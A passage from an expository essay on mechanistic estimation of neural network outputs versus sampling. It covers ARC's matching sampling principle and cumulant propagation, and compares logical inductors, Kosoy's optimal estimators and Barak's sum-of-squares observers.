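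The same formula shows why sampling fails on rare events. Suppose that p(C) = 2^−256. Then σ is about 2^−128, and the typical error doesn't fall to the size of p(C) until N reaches 2^256. With 2^80 samples, the chance of seeing a single 1 is about 2^−176, so the estimate will almost certainly be 0, just as it would be if C never output 1.

Suppose someone shows that C outputs 1 exactly when 16 independent conditions all hold, each with probability 2^−16. About 6.5 million runs that record every condition would estimate each probability to within roughly 10 per cent. Multiplying the 16 estimates would then give the probability that C outputs 1, which is 2^−256, to within roughly 40 per cent. Neyman's example has three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million.

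### The matching sampling principle

The Center calls its requirement the matching sampling principle. It concerns an architecture M, a type of computation with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network with a fixed layout whose weights are θ. Each choice of θ gives a particular function M_θ, and the task is to estimate that function's average output.

Neyman's first version gave the estimator θ and a short string of advice π about the structure of M_θ, which left a loophole because π could contain the average. The version the Center endorses therefore gives the function two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The estimator must find the average over x for a context that was not known when π was chosen. In the formula below, E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x.

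For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant factor longer than running M_θ on 1/ε² inputs;
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))];
- G is mechanistic, which is the Center's term for deductive.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. The four variables have different roles:

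| Variable | Role | Which values the principle covers |
|---|---|---|
| θ | parameters of the function | every value, including the worst |
| π | advice about θ | the most helpful string of the permitted length |
| c | the question about M_θ | random, and unknown when π is chosen |
| x | the input to average over | random |

If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages, one for each value of c, which is too many for π to list. The error bound cannot hold for every c, because c might be the code of an arbitrary program, and π would contain nothing about how that program works.

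The principle guarantees that good advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. To address this, a second version, called "train and explain", uses a training algorithm that turns random bits into θ and an explaining algorithm that turns the same bits into π in about the same time. The error bound is then an average over those bits as well as over c. In the simplest cases there is no θ, so the estimator needs no advice and only has to do well on average over random c.

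### Why the estimator must be mechanistic

Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, so only the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, makes the principle interesting. The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that an object's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. The rule also covers parts of a network, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator cannot conclude from this that they do so in general. It can still use randomness to choose what to examine.

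Neyman's example of how such an estimator could compete is a circuit with 100 input bits. A crude argument suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The advice π points out that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and G spends its time checking combinations, counting each unchecked one as 1/2. The typical errors are as follows:

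| Runs allowed | Sampling | Mechanistic, no advice | Mechanistic, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0 |

Without advice, the estimator stays at about 0.5 however many runs it makes, and sampling becomes more accurate at about 2,500 runs. With advice, the estimator is always more accurate than sampling, but at 512 runs its error is still a sizeable fraction of sampling's. This is why the Alignment Research Center asks only that an estimator match sampling in the general case. It hopes that a mechanistic method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on highly structured objects, such as trained networks.

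The benchmark is the simplest form of sampling, but the principle would nearly cover more sophisticated forms too. If the computation M is such a sampling method and the input x is its random bits, setting ε = 1 requires a mechanistic estimate as accurate as one run of the method, in about the same time. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the process that selected the parameters. They call this bold because it would mean estimating how often one chess program beats another without playing them against each other.

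### A solved case: wide random networks

Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type of neural network. Each of its L hidden layers multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights, then applies a simple function to each result. Their experiments mostly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. After the last hidden layer, a final matrix produces the outputs. The weights are independent normal random variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal random variables.

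The task is to average over inputs for one particular set of weights, so an estimator has to read those weights. If the task were to average over the weights instead, the answer would always be 0, because positive and negative final weights are equally likely. For comparison, sampling 1/ε² inputs takes on the order of n²/ε² steps and gives a mean squared error of order ε².

The algorithm is a refined form of cumulant propagation, the method that tracks selected correlations through a circuit. It never runs the network on any input. The version that tracks only means and covariances works like this:

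1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each matrix, calculate the means and covariances of the weighted sums. This step is exact if the incoming numbers are right.
3. At each ReLU, treat every value as normally distributed and calculate its new mean and variance exactly. To update the covariance of two different values, multiply it by each value's probability of being positive.
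4. Repeat for every layer, and return the means of the final outputs.

For example, a value with mean 0 and variance 1 has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341 after ReLU. If two such values have covariance 0.1, the rule gives a covariance of 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025 after ReLU. The exact covariance for a joint normal distribution is 0.0258.

With one hidden layer, the final estimate is exact because weighted sums of normal inputs are normal. In later layers the values are approximately normal, and the approximation improves as the network's width n grows because each value is a sum of n terms. Higher cumulants measure what the normal approximation leaves out. Tracking cumulants of up to K values at a time gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K when the depth is fixed.

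When K = 2, the estimator tracks covariances. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights takes about n³ steps per layer, roughly as many as running the network on n inputs. Sampling n inputs gives a mean squared error of order 1/n, while tracking covariances gives one of order 1/n².

The algorithm handles repeated neurons separately, as step 3 does for variances. The covariance of two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so its square is small enough to ignore, but a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as n grows. For odd K, the algorithm also tracks one extra total. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the sampling benchmark with leading its researchers to these details, which the 2022 version of the method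 lacked.

### What they proved and measured

Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth, a basic version of the algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same order as sampling. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster, as long as ε² is at most of order 1/n². The proofs assume that n tends to infinity, that ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, and that the function between layers is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the researchers believe the proofs extend to it.

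They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the compact versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. When compared by running time instead, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, which the researchers attribute to unoptimised code.

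In another test, the final step returned 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average was the small probability of exceeding 3. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the algorithm's relative error was below 30 per cent for probabilities of about two in a million, whereas sampling would nearly always return 0.

This result goes beyond the principle, which requires very little for rare events. If the true probability is p, an estimate of 0 has squared error p², while sampling N inputs has squared error of about p/N. Always returning 0 therefore beats sampling until N exceeds 1/p. For a probability of 2^−256, an estimator could return 0 at every feasible compute budget and still meet the error bound, but it could not distinguish 2^−256 from 2^−512. A requirement for rare events would have to limit relative error.

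### Random products

The Alignment Research Center has also matched sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on several problems where the function is a product of k random factors, F(c₁, x) × ... × F(cₖ, x). In one, each cᵢ is a random direction in n-dimensional space, and F(cᵢ, x) is 1 if x lies on the positive side of cᵢ and 0 otherwise. The average of the product is the probability that a random x lies on the positive side of all k directions.

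The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time. To stop the expression from growing exponentially, it replaces each result with the best polynomial approximation of degree d, where d is the largest whole number with n^d ≤ 1/ε². With n = 100 and a budget of 1/ε² = 1,000,000 samples, d is 3. More generally, the Center's method keeps the parts of the running product that are likely to matter most after the remaining factors are multiplied in. It can identify these parts in advance because the distribution of the remaining factors is known. A similar method handles random 3CNF formulas.

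Random sampling is much easier to match for some matrix permanents than for others. The permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix of random +1 and −1 entries is a sum of 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, products. These are uncorrelated and mostly cancel, so the permanent is typically about 1.6 × 10^9 in size, and an estimate of 0 is typically off by that much. Averaging a million randomly chosen products and scaling up gives a typical error of about 2.4 × 10^15, over a million times larger. The Center therefore describes matching sampling on such matrices as trivial. If the entries are 0 and 1 instead, the products can't cancel, and the Center's method for that case still lags further behind sampling.

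### Deep networks and an open contest

For random networks, the main unsolved problem is depth. The error of cumulant propagation grows with the number of layers L, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that it grows like (L/n)^K. Sampling error does not grow with L. They do not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as L tends to infinity, or as ε tends to 0 while the width stays fixed.

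The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announced a public contest on this problem in 2026. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the Center, an example task uses networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers and allows about 3.4 × 10^10 operations per network, enough to run the network on roughly 32,000 inputs. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. The Center strongly expects the best method to be mechanistic, so the results could be evidence for or against the principle.

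*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes an anonymous entrant's submission for networks with 32 hidden layers. Cubature estimates a function's average from its values at carefully chosen points, so it would normally involve running the network. One self-reported entry proves little, but methods of this kind are obvious rivals to purely mechanistic ones.

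### How the benchmark compares with the formal requirements

The benchmark's main advantage is that anyone can test whether an estimator meets it, by measuring the estimator's errors and running time on a class of problems and comparing them with those of sampling. Accuracy shares this advantage, but iterated estimation and error orthogonality do not.

But an estimator can meet the benchmark without satisfying linearity or respect for proofs. Suppose someone has proved that p(C) = 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the error bound permits an estimate of 0.45. The estimates for the two halves of C, with one input fixed at 0 or at 1, could both be too high and average 0.55. The benchmark also treats impossible values, such as negative probabilities, like any other error of the same size. Conversely, G_lin satisfies linearity and respect for proofs but returns 0 for every circuit when it has no proofs.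 For a circuit that outputs 1 half the time, sampling does better than that estimate with just two runs.

If a function gives the same output on every x, a single sample is enough to find its average exactly. The variance is 0, so the bound requires G to be exactly right too, even at ε = 1. A mechanistic estimator can't assume that one output is typical, so it needs π to show that the output never changes. The principle thus depends on the same belief as the no-coincidence principle, that short explanations exist for striking regularities.

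The benchmark also avoids the problem of misleading arguments, because G receives only one piece of advice, chosen to be as helpful as possible. The Alignment Research Center doesn't require G to be able to check this advice. Suppose training tries many random settings of θ and keeps the one with the most unusual average. The explaining algorithm can report this but has no short way to demonstrate it, so G has to accept the report without checking it. A version with checkable advice would need to give G more time, by a factor of the length of θ. Respect for proofs protects an estimate regardless of what other arguments the estimator receives, but one false statement in π could ruin the estimate if the estimator were built only to match sampling.

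### Does success on random objects carry over?

The most serious objection is that people rarely care about random networks. Cumulant propagation works on them because their values are close to normally distributed and the deviations that matter most involve few neurons at a time. Training can make particular deviations that involve many neurons important. Wu and colleagues may have seen this effect when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

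The Alignment Research Center accepts that its present methods rely on random weights, and compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every trained network starts out random. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice after each small change to the weights, so that the advice always specifies which deviations to track.

One proposal is to use a compressed description of θ as the advice, because any structure that could mislead an estimator could also be used to shorten the description. Once the description captures all the structure, the rest should behave like a random object, and the methods for random objects should apply. The Center says this probably doesn't work as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to invert, and the advice would then need to give a short description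 of the scrambled weights.

A related worry is that cryptography could hide a network's structure from anyone who sees only the finished weights. The Alignment Research Center replies that an explaining algorithm would watch training and record each structure as it appeared. This answers the worry only if someone can build such an algorithm. The Center's researcher admits that they do not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

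The solved cases offer little evidence either way, because random networks and random products require no advice and so cannot show that short, useful advice exists for structured objects. The Alignment Research Center has started on a case that does involve advice, a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work there, since the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. Instead, the advice π lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The coefficients fit in the advice as long as the sampling budget is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. Computing an average from them requires summing an infinite series, which the Center knows how to do fast enough only when the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input.

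## What is asked of a reasoner that learns from mathematical experience?

A deductive estimator keeps its estimate of 4.5 for an unknown digit no matter how low the known digits turn out to be. Mathematicians learn from experience as well as deduction. They come to trust a colleague whose conjectures keep proving true, and to distrust a method that has often failed, even if they can't explain why the colleague succeeds or the method fails. The standards for reasoners that learn this way require that, over many problems, no fast procedure could have found a pattern in the reasoner's errors. They do not specify which arguments should change an estimate.

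### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language. It must buy or sell shares of φ at that price, and each share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A "deductive process" supplies a growing list of proven sentences. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

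A trader is a program that reads all the prices so far, including today's, and computes how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n is polynomial in n. On day n, its holdings have a value, net of what it has paid, under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the sentences proven so far true. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed number but have no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

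Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader's largest possible loss before then is $49.50. On day 100 it owns shares worth $100 that cost $50, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day from then on, so these prices fail the test.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable, but "φ or ψ" is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

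The classical Dutch book argument rules out any set of bets that is certain to lose. A logical inductor may accept such bets, as long as no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* adds that the polynomial-time limit is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit on traders would allow an inductor that is faster to run but misses more patterns.

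### Setting prices that nobody can exploit

It is not obvious that such prices exist, because traders can react to them. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this trader by requiring trades to depend continuously on prices. A continuous trader that buys χ at 49 cents and sells it at 51 cents must do neither at some price in between, and that can be the market price.

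For any one continuous trader, there are always prices at which it has nothing to gain. The construction therefore merges all efficient traders into one:

1. List the efficient traders, and on day n consider the first n of them.
2. Scale back each trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a fixed budget. Include versions with larger and larger budgets, weighted so that all their possible losses add up to a finite amount.
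3. Add up the orders to make a single combined trader.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whichever sentences are true.

The combined trader can never gain more than $1, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, its profits would grow without limit while the others' losses stayed bounded. The combined gain would then exceed $1, which is impossible.

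The algorithm is computable but extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### What follows from the criterion

Many properties follow from this one requirement. In the list below, φ₁, φ₂, ... is a sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, even if proving them takes far longer.

- *Convergence.* The price of every sentence settles down to a limit.
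- *Coherence in the limit.* The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that has a disproof.
- *Timely learning.* If every φₙ is provable, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.
- *Learning relations.* If exactly one sentence in each of a sequence of groups is provably true, the day-n prices in the nth group approach a total of 1.
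- *Calibration.* Suppose the price of φₙ on day n is close to 80 per cent infinitely often, and every φₙ has a proof or disproof. If the share of these sentences that are true settles down, it settles near 80 per cent.
- *Trust in later beliefs.* The price of φₙ on day n approaches the price that the reasoner then expects it to have on a chosen later day. If it supposes that the later price will exceed 80 per cent, its current probability for φₙ on that supposition is at least about 80 per cent.

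Each proof describes a trader that would profit if the property failed. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. For timely learning, the trader buys a share of φₙ whenever its price on day n is below 99 cents, waits for the proof, and repeats. If the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, the trader would earn at least a cent each time, and its total profit would grow without limit.

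Timely learning lets an inductor become confident of claims before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. For each n, running the program on input n still proves the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 there. The inductor learns to be confident of the nth claim by day n, even if the run takes vastly longer. Even if it cannot predict the output, its prices for the three possibilities eventually sum to about 1.

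Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata from earlier work. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. The algorithm is inefficient and does not select what to reason about. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the approach to decision-making. Their agent must keep testing every fast strategy that comes with a high reward estimate, and follow those that achieve their estimates.

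The inductor also fails Gaifman's condition, which no computable process of this kind could meet. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, its price will stay below 1 in the limit, even though the price of each instance reaches 1.

Apart from requiring prices to lie between 0 and 1, the guarantees concern only the long run. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23 of a logical inductor, it would still be a logical inductor. The theorems on timely learning and trust in later beliefs don't limit how many days pass before the prices become reasonable. The trust property is thus a long-run counterpart of iterated estimation, which applies to every estimate.

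### A distant digit of π

Let φₙ be the claim that the digit of π at decimal place Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. For n = 1, 2 and 3, the places are 3, 7 and 61, and the digits are 1, 6 and 5. For n = 4, the place is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. φₙ is easy to write down, but nobody knows a fast way to predict whether it is true.

Suppose a tenth of these claims are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite subset in which a different proportion are true. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency 10 per cent, and prove that Pₙ(φₙ) must then approach 0.1. If the price were 30 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell a share each time it was. The trader would receive 30 cents per sale and owe $1 in a tenth of cases, for an average profit of 20 cents. It could exploit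 the market by keeping its stakes small and waiting for earlier bets to settle.

The price of any particular φₙ still eventually goes to 0 or 1, because a long enough calculation settles it. But even the fourth digit is far beyond what anyone could calculate, so the theorem has no practical use for this sequence. The theorem also assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, which nobody has proved.

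A deductive estimator gives 10 per cent immediately, but if 7s turned up at 30 per cent of these places, it would not learn that from the record. A logical inductor might start at 90 per cent, but it would eventually reach 30 per cent, even with no explanation for the excess.

Unpredictable claims can make a good reasoner look badly calibrated. Suppose one sentence states that the first of these digits is even, the next ten all state that the second is even, the next hundred that the third is even, and so on. A probability of 50 per cent for each is reasonable, but each digit decides the truth of about 90 per cent of the sentences up to the end of its block, so the share of true sentences swings up and down forever. A stronger version of the theorem shows that the probabilities still approach 50 per cent if the parities are unpredictable. It considers only selections of sentences spaced far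 enough apart for the reasoner to learn earlier answers before making later guesses.

### Errors that no fast test can predict

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with a car whose number plate reads 7614829. A friend offers 10 to 1 odds that the number is composite. By the prime number theorem, about 6.3 per cent of integers of that size are prime. Since 2, 3 and 5 do not divide this one, its chance of being prime rises by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24 per cent. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22.) Betting on prime is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 9 per cent, so the bet is worth taking, even though the number is in fact composite (271 × 28,099).

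Kosoy doubts that every mathematical sentence has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows whether a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" would ever be settled. The theory instead concerns a class of questions. For each size k, a distribution supplies a random question x with a definite answer f(x), which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let E denote the average over questions of size k. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time test S with bounded output,

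E[(P(x) − f(x))·S(x)] is negligible.

"Negligible" means shrinking faster than any power of 1/k. S may also use the estimate P(x). The condition is multiaccuracy with every fast program as a predictor.

An estimator that meets this condition is also as accurate as any fast rival Q. Expanding the square gives

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)] + E[(Q − P)²].

Q − P is itself a fast test, so the middle term is negligible, and the last term cannot be negative. The converse holds too, for the same reason as with accuracy for a single predictor.

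Sometimes the optimal estimate is 1/2, even when the available information determines the answer. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let g be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Suppose we choose random bit strings x and y, reveal g(x) and y, and ask whether the number of places where x and y both have a 1 is odd. g(x) determines x, so together with y it determines the answer. Kosoy shows that always answering 1/2 is still optimal, because a fast program that did noticeably better could be used to reverse g.

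Optimal estimators also obey approximate versions of several laws of probability:

- *Calibration.* Among questions with estimates between a and b, the average answer is close to that range, as long as these questions are not too rare.
- *Addition.* If two properties never hold together, adding optimal estimates for them gives an optimal estimate for "either".
- *Conditioning.* Dividing the estimate for "both" by the estimate for one of them gives an optimal estimate of the other among questions where the first holds, if such questions are not too rare.
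- *Independence.* For properties that are independent in a suitable sense, the product of the estimates is optimal for "both".

Any two optimal estimators for the same class also give nearly the same estimates on average. The requirements on deductive estimators lack this advantage, since very different estimators can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs.

### When optimal estimators exist

Kosoy proves two general existence theorems. They use a weaker meaning of "negligible", under which an estimator's shortfall must be small across most computing budgets but may occasionally be large.

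The first theorem covers every class of questions, but the estimator needs a short string of advice for each size and computing budget. The advice is the best program of the permitted length, and finding it may take a great deal of computation or be impossible for any algorithm.

The second theorem needs no such advice if a fast program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator tries every short program on a sample of these questions and uses the one with the smallest average squared error. With a budget of a million steps per run, it tries all programs of up to 19 bits on 130,321 sample questions, which could take more than 10^17 steps. This total is polynomial in the budget, but few useful programs fit in 19 bits.

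Some classes have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the digit of π at place Ack(k, k) is a 7. One fast program always answers 0 and another always answers 1, so for each k one of them is right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both, so it must be almost perfect for all large k. Always estimating 0.1 fails because the squared error is 0.01 whenever the digit is not a 7. If no fast program can compute these digits, no optimal estimator exists.

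This problem arises because the class has only one question of each size. If the place is instead a random number below 2^k, always answering 0 gives an average squared error of about 0.1, while always answering 0.1 gives about 0.09. The optimal estimate is then 0.1, if fast programs cannot predict the digits. A logical inductor can use 10 per cent for the original sequence because its traders have to profit over many days, and they cannot do so by always betting on the same answer.

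The number plate example does not quite fit the theory either. Fast algorithms can test whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator would have to answer that question almost perfectly too. Kosoy suggests using a stricter definition of "fast" for such cases.

### Beliefs of bounded observers

In *A different type of pseudo*, Barak (2015) compares assigning a probability to an ancestor's eye colour with assigning one to the digit of π at place 10^(10^10). In a later post, *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016), he asks what any observer with limited computing power should believe about a fact that the available data already determine.

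His example is a network of n points, some of which are joined by lines. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. Someone says that the network has a single largest clique, with k points, and asks for the probability that point 17 belongs to it. The network determines whether point 17 belongs, but no known algorithm can find this out quickly in general.

An observer who has not looked at the network can start with k/n and then update on features that are easy to compute. Suppose n = 10,000 and k = 40, half of all other pairs are joined at random, and point 17 has 5,100 lines. A point outside the clique has about 5,000 lines on average and a point inside it about 5,020, with a typical spread of 50 for both. A count of 5,100 is therefore about twice as likely for a point inside the clique as for one outside, and the estimate rises from 0.4 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.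 Counting triangles and larger patterns would refine the estimate further.

Barak wants such estimates to satisfy four conditions:

- They are right on average when the hidden clique and the network come from the assumed distribution.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- They respect everything that a chosen proof system can infer from the data. If points 17 and 27 are not joined, for example, the estimated probability that both are in the clique is 0.
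- A simple, fast calculation produces them.

He favours sum-of-squares as the proof system because it captures the best known algorithms for many problems. He therefore hopes that an estimate that respects it would represent the beliefs of all observers with similar computing power, but this is unproven.

Barak and five co-authors constructed such estimates for low-degree polynomials in the membership of the clique. They required the estimates to be right on average even when weighted by any low-degree function of the network, much as Kosoy requires for every fast test. The hard part was proving that the estimate of a square is never negative, a condition that cumulant propagation often violates.

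These estimates remain consistent even when a random network has no hidden clique. An observer limited to sum-of-squares reasoning cannot tell that the clique is missing, so it still has to estimate which points belong to it. Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. The result shows a limit of one proof system, and Barak says a fuller theory of such beliefs has not yet been discovered.

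### The standards side by side

| | Deductive estimator | Logical inductor | Optimal estimator | Barak's observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An expression and a set of arguments | A growing list of proven sentences | A question, sometimes with advice or solved examples | Data, such as a network |
| When guarantees hold | For every estimate | In the limit, as days pass | On average, as questions grow larger | Sums and inferences at once; accuracy on average |
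| Needs a distribution? | No, except for accuracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a new argument change the estimate at once? | Yes, if it proves a bound that the estimate violates | Not necessarily, even if it is a proof | No, as arguments are not an input | No, as the proof system is fixed in advance |

The estimators differ most in the last row. Given Cole's factorisation of 2^67 − 1, an estimator that respects proofs must rule out primality at once. A logical inductor must do so eventually, but its criterion doesn't limit how long this takes. Kosoy's estimator can remain badly wrong about this number forever if the question is only one of many of the same size.

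But none of these three standards requires anyone to decide what counts as a good argument. For example, a method might estimate the chance that two consecutive numbers are both prime by multiplying the density of primes by itself. An inductor would learn to give that method less weight because its predictions would keep failing, and it would not need to be given the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

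### Would a logical inductor trust heuristic arguments?

Christiano and colleagues claim that a logical inductor would learn to trust heuristic arguments without recognising them as arguments. The theorems support this for claims that come in long sequences and can eventually be checked.

Let φₙ be the claim that the number of twin prime pairs below 2^n is within 1 per cent of the corrected estimate based on the presumption of independence. If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is true, φₙ is true for every large enough n. Counting the pairs would prove each of these claims, but the known methods soon become far too slow. By timely learning, the inductor's price for φₙ on day n then approaches 1 as n grows, long before the count for that n is finished. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

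A similar result covers arguments that give intermediate probabilities. Suppose a fast program turns the nth argument into a probability pₙ, and no efficient test that waits for feedback can find a pattern in the program's remaining errors. Then Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ approaches 0. A fast deductive estimator with good arguments could be such a program, so a logical inductor's probabilities would have to match the estimator's in the long run.

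The inductor would treat an equally successful program with no arguments behind it the same way, because its trust depends only on the record of results. It therefore does not help anyone write down what makes a heuristic argument valid, which is a serious limitation for the Alignment Research Center's purposes.

The claim is also much weaker for an argument about a single statement. A deductive estimator should immediately take into account the identity that reverses the heuristic estimate for a³ + b³ = c³, but a logical inductor is not required to do so until there is a proof, and even then it only has to do so eventually.

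Success on finite counts also does not guarantee the right belief about an infinite claim. A logical inductor may be nearly certain, for each large n, that the estimate for twin primes will be accurate below 2^n, and still be unsure that there are infinitely many twin primes. If the twin prime conjecture has neither a proof nor a disproof, the probability the inductor assigns to it will converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and the logical induction criterion does not determine which value.
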